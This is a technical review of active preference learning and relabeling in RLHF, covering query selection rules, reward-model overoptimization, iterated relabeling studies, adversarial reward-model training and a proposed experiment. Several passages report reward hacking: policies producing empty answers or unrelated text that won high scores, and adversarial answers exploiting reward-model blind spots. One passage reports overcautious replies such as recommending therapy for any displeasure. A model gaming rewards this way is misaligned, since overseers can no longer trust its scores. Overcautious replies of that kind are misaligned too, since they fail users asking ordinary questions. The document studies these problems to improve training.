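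| Double Thompson sampling | 0.27 | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | 2.78 | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2.59 | +12.0 | +33.9 |
| Small and large Qwen, no labels | 1.63 | +13.7 | +10.0 |

The two rules that had worked in the Google DeepMind studies trained worse policies than random choice did. Double Thompson sampling found very good answers but compared them with others nearly as good, and DPO learned little from the small difference. Infomax mostly picked answers from small, older models, whose quality was erratic and so hard to predict.

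The rules that selected for large gaps produced much better policies. With 5,000 to 10,000 pairs, they outperformed 60,000 random pairs. But the unlabeled Qwen pairs produced even better policies, so this kind of gain is not a reason to ask people for labels.

Triggered relabeling has to keep the reward model accurate, and the advantage over random choice is much smaller for that model. Infomax led by 1.9 points, just below the two points the team considers meaningful, and DeltaUCB led by 6.1. But when the team repeated the two gap-seeking rules with five random seeds, their average reward model gains were 27.7 and 28.2 points, about the same as the 27.8 for random choice. The repeated runs may have used different settings, but they cast doubt on the lead. The policy gains persisted in the same runs, at 11.4 and 10.1 points.

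### What the labels train

The results conflict partly because some methods use labels to train a reward model and others use them to train the policy directly. In DPO, each label trains the policy on the two answers the rater saw. In Asghari and colleagues' method, labels train only the reward model, which then scores many other pairs to train the policy. The policy learns from 256 of these scored pairs for every 64 labeled pairs. A comparison between two poor answers can therefore be useful if it corrects the reward model's scores, even though neither answer is worth imitating.

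The infomax row above fits this explanation, because the infomax pairs trained a slightly better reward model than random pairs did, but a worse policy. Asghari and colleagues also tried training the policy directly from labels, without a reward model, but couldn't make this approach competitive with their online method.

Choosing queries by uncertainty doesn't guarantee a gain over random choice. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, double Thompson sampling produced the worse reward model of the two. That study used RewardBench 2, which tests reward models on a broad range of answers, whereas Dwaracherla and colleagues tested only the ability to pick the best answer.

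### Different rules under the same name

The studies also use different versions of the same rules. Asghari and colleagues' infomax measures the variance of the predicted choice, while the version in *ActiveUltraFeedback* compares one answer's highest plausible score with the other's lowest, as *RewardUQ* does.

Suppose the plausible scores for answer A run from 1 to 5 and those for answer B from 0 to 4, but every ensemble member puts A exactly one point ahead. Each member then gives A a 73% chance of winning, so the variance is zero and Asghari and colleagues' rule would not pick the pair. The other version compares opposite ends of the two ranges, so A's chance of winning runs from 5% to 99% and the pair looks very informative. This could be one reason why infomax in *ActiveUltraFeedback* collected so many answers from erratic models, whose individual scores are uncertain whether or not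 the ensemble members disagree about which answer is better.

Papers also test different versions of Muldrew and colleagues' rule. *Random Is Hard to Beat* chooses the pairs with the largest reward gap, as the original does. *CoAct* (2026), which proposes a method for dividing preference labeling between people and AI, uses the rule as a baseline but picks the pairs with the lowest certainty. A result for one version is therefore weak evidence about the other.

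Large gaps helped in *ActiveUltraFeedback* but not in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, which is more puzzling because both train policies with DPO. Their gap estimates differ in quality. *ActiveUltraFeedback* starts from a backbone that other researchers had tuned on millions of comparisons. The implicit reward in online DPO, by contrast, depends on the few thousand labels collected so far, so its early gaps may be mostly noise. The answers also differ, because two samples from one policy rarely differ as much as answers from a tiny model and a very large one.

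*Random Is Hard to Beat* tests only Muldrew and colleagues' rule, and lists this as a limitation. Its results are good evidence against using that rule in online DPO, but weak evidence about infomax with a separate reward model.

### How good random pairs already are

A query rule can gain more over random choice when random pairs are uninformative and there are many pairs to choose from. Dwaracherla and colleagues could choose among 4,950 pairs from 100 answers, and Asghari and colleagues among 120 pairs from 16 answers. Random pairs from a single policy often waste a label. In an example from Asghari and colleagues, the prompt asks whether a comment is positive or negative. The least informative pair among the 16 answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral." A rater's choice between the first two reveals almost nothing about which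 classification is right.

In online DPO, the selection rule in *Random Is Hard to Beat* has only two answers per prompt to choose from, so it can change which prompts get labeled but can't find a better pair for a given prompt. This fits the explanation that the number of candidates matters.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* had 30 answers and 435 possible pairs per prompt, and choosing pairs by infomax produced a worse policy than choosing them at random. But its random pairs came from very different models and had an average quality gap of nearly one point on a five-point scale, so they were much better training data than two samples from one model. The paper also varied the pool of models used with double reversed Thompson sampling and found that variety mattered more than the number of candidates. The five largest and five smallest models together did about as well as all 30, while the 15 largest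 alone did much worse.

In triggered relabeling, the candidates come from the policy being trained, so the Google DeepMind setup is closer to it in this respect. Policies tend to produce less varied answers as training goes on, which would make random pairs less useful but also leave any selection rule less to choose from. None of the four studies measures which effect is larger.

### Strong pretraining and weak baselines

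*Random Is Hard to Beat* attributes its results to the strength of modern pretrained models. It argues that alignment mostly adjusts the style of a model that already has the knowledge it needs, so almost any sample of its answers is informative enough. This can't be the whole explanation, because Asghari and colleagues' Gemma model is larger than any policy in *Random Is Hard to Beat* and still gained from choosing pairs instead of sampling them at random. Both studies started from models that had been through supervised fine-tuning.

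The choice of baseline explains more of the difference between the results. The tenfold saving is relative to offline RLHF, whose labels all concern the starting policy's answers. *Random Is Hard to Beat* compares its rule with random pairs from the current policy, which corresponds to Asghari and colleagues' online version. A developer who already collects labels during training would be comparing against that online version, so the expected gain from adding uncertainty is less than tenfold, though Asghari and colleagues don't report how much less.

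Uneven tuning can also favor one method. Dwaracherla and colleagues tuned the learning rate and other settings separately for each rule, including random choice, which makes their comparison fairer. Asghari and colleagues say they developed all four versions by trial and error, but don't say how much effort went into each.

### Who judges the result

In three of the four studies, the same model supplied the labels and scored the results. A high win rate in those studies means that the policy or reward model learned what that labeler prefers, including its mistakes. This can make efficient learning look better than it is.

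In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Gemma 2B's answers averaged 206 characters at the start of training with Beaver, a reward model trained to score safety. By step 500, all sixteen sampled answers were empty, and the win rate was above 70%. An empty answer can't be harmful, so a safety score may well favor it. With DeBERTa as the labeler, some policies won more than 90% of comparisons while answering questions with unrelated text.

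The apparent winner also depended on the labeler. On harmlessness, the active rule had a higher win rate than random choice in five of the six comparisons that used Beaver (a safety-specific labeler) or DeBERTa (a weak one), and in none of the three that used GPT-5-mini. Some of those wins occurred because the random-choice runs collapsed, and in others the margin was within the spread between runs.

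*ActiveUltraFeedback* avoids most of this problem because it tests its policies on math, instruction following and common misconceptions as well as on an AI-judged win rate. The win rate produces the largest differences, but the rules in the table rank in much the same order without it. Over the other three tests, double reversed Thompson sampling gained 8.3 points, random choice 3.6 and infomax 1.6.

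The choice of labeler also mattered in this project. Policies trained on labels from a reward model were significantly worse than those trained on labels from the team's AI judge, even though the reward model scored higher on RewardBench 2. The team kept the judge, which agreed with human labels on 62.7% of a set of comparisons.

No study changes these differences one at a time, so it is uncertain which matters most. The evidence best fits the view that choosing by uncertainty helps when the labels train a reward model, the rule measures disagreement about the choice itself, and random pairs from the policy are often near copies. *Random Is Hard to Beat* meets none of these conditions, except perhaps the last. A direct test would add Muldrew and colleagues' rule and the two versions of infomax to Asghari and colleagues' online loop, with random pairs as the baseline and an independent judge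 scoring the results.

### Tests with real raters

None of these experiments has people answer new questions chosen by each method. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* comes closer because its rules select from stored human choices, but it collects no new answers and trains no policy on the result. Christiano and colleagues used live raters in 2017, but they used a simulated rater to compare choosing queries by disagreement with choosing them at random.

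Simulated raters aren't necessarily easier to learn from than human ones, because their labels can be less consistent. In Dwaracherla and colleagues' study, the simulator gave the same label twice for only about 62% of queries on average, while InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

The simulator gives each answer a fixed score, and its labeling errors follow the Bradley-Terry formula, which the reward model also assumes. Real raters differ in their values and get tired, so the Google DeepMind results may overstate what uncertainty rules would achieve with people.

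Simulated labels also arrive instantly. At crowd prices, 20,000 human labels would cost about $27,000, compared with $266,000 for the 200,000 labels of offline RLHF. But the online method needs its labels in more than 300 consecutive batches, which would take ten raters about 170 working hours. Offline RLHF can spread its 200,000 comparisons over as many raters as a developer can hire, because all the questions are ready from the start.

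### Which pair to ask about, not whether to ask

The DeepMind studies and *ActiveUltraFeedback* collect exactly one label for every prompt, however confident the reward model is. Their results therefore show which pair to label, but not whether a prompt needs a label, which is what a trigger has to determine.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* and *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* choose between prompts, but each batch has a fixed size. Ji and colleagues tested a threshold that is closer to a trigger, but only on stored answers.

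Testing a trigger in Asghari and colleagues' loop would take little extra work. The method already computes the variance of every pair, so a developer could skip prompts whose highest variance falls below a threshold and let the reward model score those answers without a label. A second run would spend the same total number of labels on randomly chosen prompts, with infomax still picking the pair. The difference between the two runs would show how much choosing when to ask helps, apart from choosing which pair to ask about. Asghari and colleagues list choosing prompts as future work, as does *ActiveUltraFeedback*.

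## Whether relabeling keeps the reward model accurate as the policy changes

New labels affect the policy only after developers refit the reward model and train the policy against it again. Developers must decide how to combine the new labels with the old ones, whether to refit the reward model from scratch or adjust it slightly, and whether to restart the policy or continue from where it stopped. Several experiments show that regular relabeling reduces overoptimization, but none shows that it eliminates it. A policy that has already overoptimized may not recover even when the new labels are good.

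### Weekly updates at Anthropic

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early case of regular relabeling, in which Anthropic updated its reward models and policies about once a week with new comparisons from crowdworkers.

Bai and colleagues collected new labels because the reward model became unreliable at high scores. On ordinary test pairs, its predicted probabilities were close to the rates at which crowdworkers preferred each answer. But on pairs in which both answers scored above a cutoff, its accuracy fell as the cutoff rose. Bai and colleagues suggest that good answers are harder to tell apart, that two high-scoring answers tend to have similar scores, and that the data contained few good answers to learn from. Relabeling addresses only the shortage of good answers in the data.

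They also split their comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half, trained a policy against one model and scored its answers with the other. The two models agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used for training gave higher scores. This test probably understates how much the training model overrates the policy's answers, because both halves came from the same kind of data and the two models may share mistakes.

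Each round of their loop had four steps:

1. Train the best policy possible against the current reward model.
2. Have crowdworkers compare that policy's answers.
3. Mix the new comparisons with all the old ones and fit new reward models.
4. Train new policies against them, starting again from the original model.

Reinforcement learning makes a policy's answers less varied, which would also make the new comparisons less varied. To limit this, the team collected labels on answers from several saved copies of the policy at once, taken from different rounds and different points in training.

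A controlled experiment tested whether the new data helped by training two 52-billion-parameter policies that differed only in their reward models. The first reward model was fitted to 44,000 comparisons of early models' answers. The second was fitted to the same number of comparisons, a third each from early models, best-of-n selection and the RLHF policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the second reward model. This is better evidence than most later studies offer, because people both supplied the labels and judged the result. But it is only one pair of runs, and it doesn't separate the effect of the RLHF policies' answers from that of best-of-n selection.

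The final reward model, fitted to all the data, predicted 74% of raters' choices between early models' answers, 70% between best-of-n answers and 67% between the RLHF policies' answers. Raters probably agree less about two good answers, so the decline doesn't mean that relabeling failed. But a developer who tested the reward model only on pairs from early models would overestimate its accuracy on the current policy by seven points. Crowdworkers' ratings of the policies also fell short of the gains the reward model predicted.

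At an earlier stage of the project, many policies gave exaggerated replies to sensitive questions, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. More labels of the same kind would not have fixed this. To collect the harmlessness labels, crowdworkers had tried to provoke bad replies and then chosen the more harmful of two. These labels showed which bad replies were worse but gave little information about what a good reply would look like. The team partly fixed the problem by training on more helpfulness prompts, and planned to ask raters to choose the best reply instead.

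### Four rounds with simulated raters

Wolf and colleagues varied the steps of the iterated RLHF loop one at a time. Their policy had 410 million parameters, most of their reward models had 70 million, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model replaced the human raters. In each round, the policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, the gold model labeled the pairs, and PPO trained the policy for 6,000 steps against a new reward model. They ran four rounds and used eight random seeds for almost every configuration. They collected labels on a fixed schedule, regardless of the reward model's uncertainty.

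The most reliable method pooled all the labels collected so far and restarted the policy from the starting model each round. The gap between the proxy and gold scores narrowed each round, and the policy reached a higher gold score at the same KL divergence. In the first round, the gold score became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200, but by the fourth round it stayed positive at that KL divergence. For most methods the gains leveled off after three rounds, and every method still showed a little overoptimization after four.

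Average scores do not show all of the remaining disagreement between proxy and gold scores. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores after putting both on the same scale. In every round, the two distributions moved apart again at high KL divergence, most quickly in the first round. Disagreement at the top of the scale matters most because training pushes the policy toward the highest-scoring answers.

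Some of the improvement probably came from having more labels, since pooling raised the total from 1,000 in the first round to 4,000 in the fourth. Gao and colleagues' reward models did little better than chance below about 2,000 comparisons, so Wolf and colleagues' first reward model may have been very weak. They did not run a control with 4,000 labels on the starting policy's answers, but they did try two versions that kept the training set at a constant size. One used only the latest 1,000 labels, and the other drew equally from all rounds. Both prevented the collapse at high KL divergence, so labels on the newer policies' answers helped even without a larger dataset.

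Pooling gave higher gold scores than the equal mixture, which scored slightly higher than the latest labels alone. Pooling takes more computation, because four rounds of refitting process 10,000 labels instead of 4,000, but refitting costs little compared with buying human labels. Reusing the old reward models instead of the old labels worked less well. Averaging their scores or weights was no better than using the newest model alone, although ensembles of 160-million-parameter reward models nearly matched pooling by the fourth round.

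*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) also pooled labels and restarted policies, using a 7-billion-parameter model. After three rounds, with another model supplying the labels, its policy beat policies trained once on the starting model's answers.

A reward model trained on pooled old and new labels can still misjudge a habit that appears in every new answer. Suppose the policy now formats everything as a list. Both answers in each new pair are lists, so the labels show which list people prefer, but not whether they want a list at all. The old pairs contain few lists, so they don't settle the question either. Comparing a current answer with one from an earlier policy would settle it. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) does this in every round, pairing an answer from the current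 policy with one from the previous policy. It asks for a label each time and uses uncertainty only to steer the policy toward answers that might be good.

### Restarting or continuing the policy

Restarting discards the computation used to train the previous policy. Wolf and colleagues therefore also tested continuing from that policy and starting from a point between the old starting weights and the trained ones, but neither did better than restarting.

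When training continued without restarts, the policy overoptimized in the first two rounds, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. With restarts and the same equal mixture of labels, the policy improved every round. Starting from the intermediate point led to steady gains on average, but the runs that had overoptimized most did not recover.

One reason is that long training leaves a policy writing nearly the same answer every time. Reinforcement learning improves a policy by favoring the better of its sampled answers, so when they are all alike, there is no better answer to favor, even with a perfectly accurate reward model. The KL penalty may have added to the difficulty, because in the intermediate version it measured distance from the policy at the start of the round. Once that starting policy was already bad, the penalty pulled the new policy back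 toward it.

If the new labels arrive after the gold score has fallen, developers should refit the reward model and return to an earlier copy of the policy. Continuing with the current policy is more reasonable if the trigger fires early, while the policy's answers are still varied.

Restarting training takes a lot of computation when updates are frequent. In the periodic version that Asghari and colleagues tested, both models restart training at fixed intervals, which means nearly eight complete training runs for 200,000 labels. They say that shorter intervals improve the result but make the computation burdensome, so their online version makes small updates instead.

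### Collapse despite fresh labels

Asghari and colleagues report that earlier online RLHF methods improve for a while and then "tank", meaning their win rate drops sharply. Stopping training before the drop or lowering the learning rate avoided it, but both produced a worse policy than their own fix.

That fix changes the signal that tells the policy how strongly to favor an answer. Without it, the signal for answer Y against answer Y′ is p − 1/2, where p is the reward model's probability that a rater picks Y. Asghari and colleagues add a small positive constant ε, which they call an affirmative nudge:

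signal = p − 1/2 + ε

If p is 0.7, the original signals are +0.20 for Y and −0.20 for Y′. Adding an illustrative ε of 0.02 changes them to +0.22 and −0.18. If the reward model can't tell the answers apart, so that p is 0.5, both signals are +0.02 instead of zero.

The paper doesn't explain why this works. Negative signals are one possible cause of the collapse, because lowering the probability of a bad answer's words raises the probability of other words in the same positions, including nonsensical ones. The nudge weakens the negative signals and pulls the policy toward text it already writes.

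In standard policy-gradient training, adding a positive constant to every signal would not change the average update, because its effects on different sampled answers cancel. But Asghari and colleagues sample each token from only the five most likely. If the update applies to the model's full distribution, the effects no longer cancel, and the constant raises the combined probability of those five tokens, which would keep the policy from drifting toward unlikely text.

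The collapse occurred even though the reward model received 64 new labels on the current policy's answers after every batch. The solution changed only the policy update, so outdated reward scores were probably not the whole cause. Ensemble disagreement might not signal such a collapse, and relabeling might not fix it. Developers also need to check the policy's answers directly, for example by having an independent judge score a random sample.

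Each update to the reward model in this loop uses only the newest batch of labels. Wolf and colleagues' results suggest that mixing in older labels might help, since their reward models did worse when trained only on the newest ones. But their newest set held just 1,000 labels from a single policy, whereas the online reward model keeps the weights it learned from all earlier batches.

### Reweighting the labels developers already have

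In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) refit the reward model without collecting new labels. They weight each old pair of answers by the probability that the current policy would write both answers, divided by the probability that the starting policy would, as in the weighted conformal methods described earlier.

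Ackermann and colleagues assume that a reward model can't reproduce human preferences exactly, so any fit is a compromise. Even with unlimited labels, an ordinary fit finds the best compromise only for the starting policy's answers. Weighting the labels shifts that compromise toward the answers the policy writes now. They prove that the weighted fit approaches the best reward model for the current policy as labels accumulate, with an error bound that grows in proportion to the largest weight.

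They refit the reward model after every 100,000 training samples and continued the policy from where it was. They also moved the reference point of the KL penalty to the policy at the start of each stage. An 8-billion-parameter gold model supplied the labels and judged the policies' answers against reference answers:

| Policy and task | PPO with one reward model | Reweighted, three stages |
|---|---|---|
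| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 66.1% | 69.5% |

Much of the gain came from moving the KL reference. In separate single runs on summaries, PPO won 59.6% of comparisons. Moving the KL reference without changing the reward model raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. The last two gains, of 1.1 and 3.1 points, could be due to chance, because the standard deviation between seeds in the main experiment was 1.7 to 2.9 points.

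The weights were also nearly equal. Ackermann and colleagues raised the probability ratios to the power 0.001 because the raw ratios vary so widely. A pair that the current policy is a million times more likely to write therefore gets a weight of only 1.014, and the refitted reward model trained on almost the same data as before. Some of the remaining gain may come from refitting itself, if the new model makes different random errors from the one the policy had learned to exploit. The comparison of weight settings doesn't include a run with equal weights, which would show whether the correction has any effect.

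Ackermann and colleagues' policies continued successfully from stage to stage, unlike those in Wolf and colleagues' experiment. This is likely because their KL penalty weight was 0.05, compared with 0.0001 in Wolf and colleagues' experiment, so the policy had probably not overoptimized badly before each refit. The two weights aren't strictly comparable, though, because the reward scales may differ. Refitting more often made the results worse. Ackermann and colleagues suspect the cause was early errors in PPO's value network, which predicts the reward an answer will get and has to start again after each refit.

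Reweighting can make better use of existing labels, but it can't replace missing ones. For example, if no labeled pair compares a list with ordinary prose, reweighting can't show whether people want lists.

### Searching for failures before the policy finds them

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* looks for the reward model's mistakes on purpose, with a method called Adv-RM. It trains a second policy to write answers that the target reward model scores highly and another reward model scores very low:

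1. For each prompt, take the average score that the target gives to ordinary answers as a threshold.
2. If a new answer scores above the threshold, reward the adversarial policy with the target's score minus λ times the other model's score, where λ is about 8 to 12. Otherwise, give it a low reward.
3. Keep answers with an unusually large value of this difference and pair each with an ordinary answer. Label the ordinary answer as preferred, without asking a person.
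4. Add about 1,000 such pairs to the original data, refit the reward model from scratch and repeat.

After two rounds of training, the search no longer found successful attacks. Before this training, four human annotators confirmed that the adversarial answer was worse in 100% of the sampled attacks on a 27-billion-parameter reward model, 83% on a 70-billion-parameter model and 79% on a 340-billion-parameter model. The reward models had given high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, contained gibberish in the middle of a long text or had no punctuation.

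Policies trained against the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as in ordinary RLHF. In the experiment with a gold model, the best score rose only slightly, so the main benefit was that the score began to decline later. Using more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the policy worse, perhaps because the pairs were too similar.

Adv-RM can find errors that triggered relabeling would reveal late or never. When the researchers deliberately overtrained an ordinary policy instead, annotators judged only 18% to 24% of its answers to be successful attacks. Many of the others were still good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting. But the real policy might never write some of the adversarial answers, and training on their labels would then correct irrelevant mistakes.

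The search took 672 GPU-hours in total, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF. At the $1.75 an hour quoted earlier, the extra 448 hours cost about $780. Human labels for 1,000 pairs cost about $1,330 at crowd prices, so the two approaches cost similar amounts at this scale. They also combine well, because raters could check the automatic labels. Some of those labels are probably wrong if annotators reject about a fifth of the attacks on the largest model.

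The study also found that the correlation between disagreement and gold score was −0.05 among ordinary answers and −0.70 among adversarial ones. This suggests that a trigger should have a threshold high enough to ignore ordinary variation. But with such a large λ, the measured disagreement may mostly reflect the second reward model's low score, which is itself evidence of a bad answer. The method also misses errors that both reward models make, just as ensembles miss errors that all their members make.

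### Triggered against scheduled relabeling

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have compared triggered and scheduled relabeling at the same label budget using gold reward. Bai and colleagues, Wolf and colleagues, and Asghari and colleagues all collect labels on a schedule. Ji and colleagues used a threshold, but on stored answers that didn't change as the policy trained.

Indirect evidence suggests that relabeling on a fixed schedule can waste effort. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) trains a model to predict its own behavior, using answers saved before training as the labels. Replacing them with the current model's answers added 25% to 60% to the running time without improving quality, because the answers had barely changed after about 250 steps. These labels were automatic, but paying people to label nearly unchanged answers would similarly waste money.

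Outside RLHF, *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) finds that thresholds for retraining are hard to set. Thresholds that trigger retraining more readily work better when retraining is cheaper, but developers can't know in advance which value suits their costs. The paper's method instead forecasts future costs and accounts for uncertainty in the forecast.

Wolf and colleagues' setup would be a practical base for a direct test. Each run would use 8,000 labels over four rounds of policy training. Except in the control with all labels up front, it would start with 5,000 labels on the starting policy's answers and add 1,000 after each of the first three rounds:

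| Run | When a round ends and labels are collected | Pairs labeled |
|---|---|---|
| All labels up front | Before training | Random |
| Scheduled, random | After a fixed number of steps | Random |
| Scheduled, selected | After a fixed number of steps | Highest disagreement |
| Triggered, random | When disagreement passes a threshold | Random |
| Triggered, selected | When disagreement passes a threshold | Highest disagreement |

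Comparing the scheduled and triggered runs that label random pairs would isolate the effect of timing, and comparing the two scheduled runs would isolate the effect of choosing pairs instead of sampling them at random. Every run would pool its labels and restart the policy after each refit, so the length of the early rounds would affect only which answers get labeled. The last round should be the same length in every run. If the trigger doesn't fire within a round, the matching scheduled run should also skip a batch, so that both get the same number of labels. The researchers should tune the schedule in pilot runs as carefully as the trigger's threshold. Otherwise, triggered relabeling could do better only because the schedule was badly timed.

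The main results would be the final gold score and how far it fell from its peak. At each refit, the researchers should also measure the reward model's accuracy on random pairs from the current policy, using held-out gold labels. They should compare when the trigger fires with when the gold score peaks, as in the test of disagreement proposed earlier. The gold model should come from a different pretraining run than the proxies, so that it doesn't share their mistakes, and its labels should be noisy, so that the task isn't too easy. A second version of the experiment should delay each batch of labels while the policy keeps training, to test whether the trigger fires early enough to allow for the time human raters take.

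If results vary between seeds by about 2.5 points, as the win rates did in Ackermann and colleagues' main experiment, detecting a three-point difference would take about 11 seeds per type of run. Wolf and colleagues needed about 53 hours on one GPU for four rounds and the gold scoring, so 55 runs would take about 2,900 GPU-hours, or roughly $5,100. Researchers could then repeat only the best triggered run and the matching scheduled run with human raters, with crowd labels costing about $10,600 per run.
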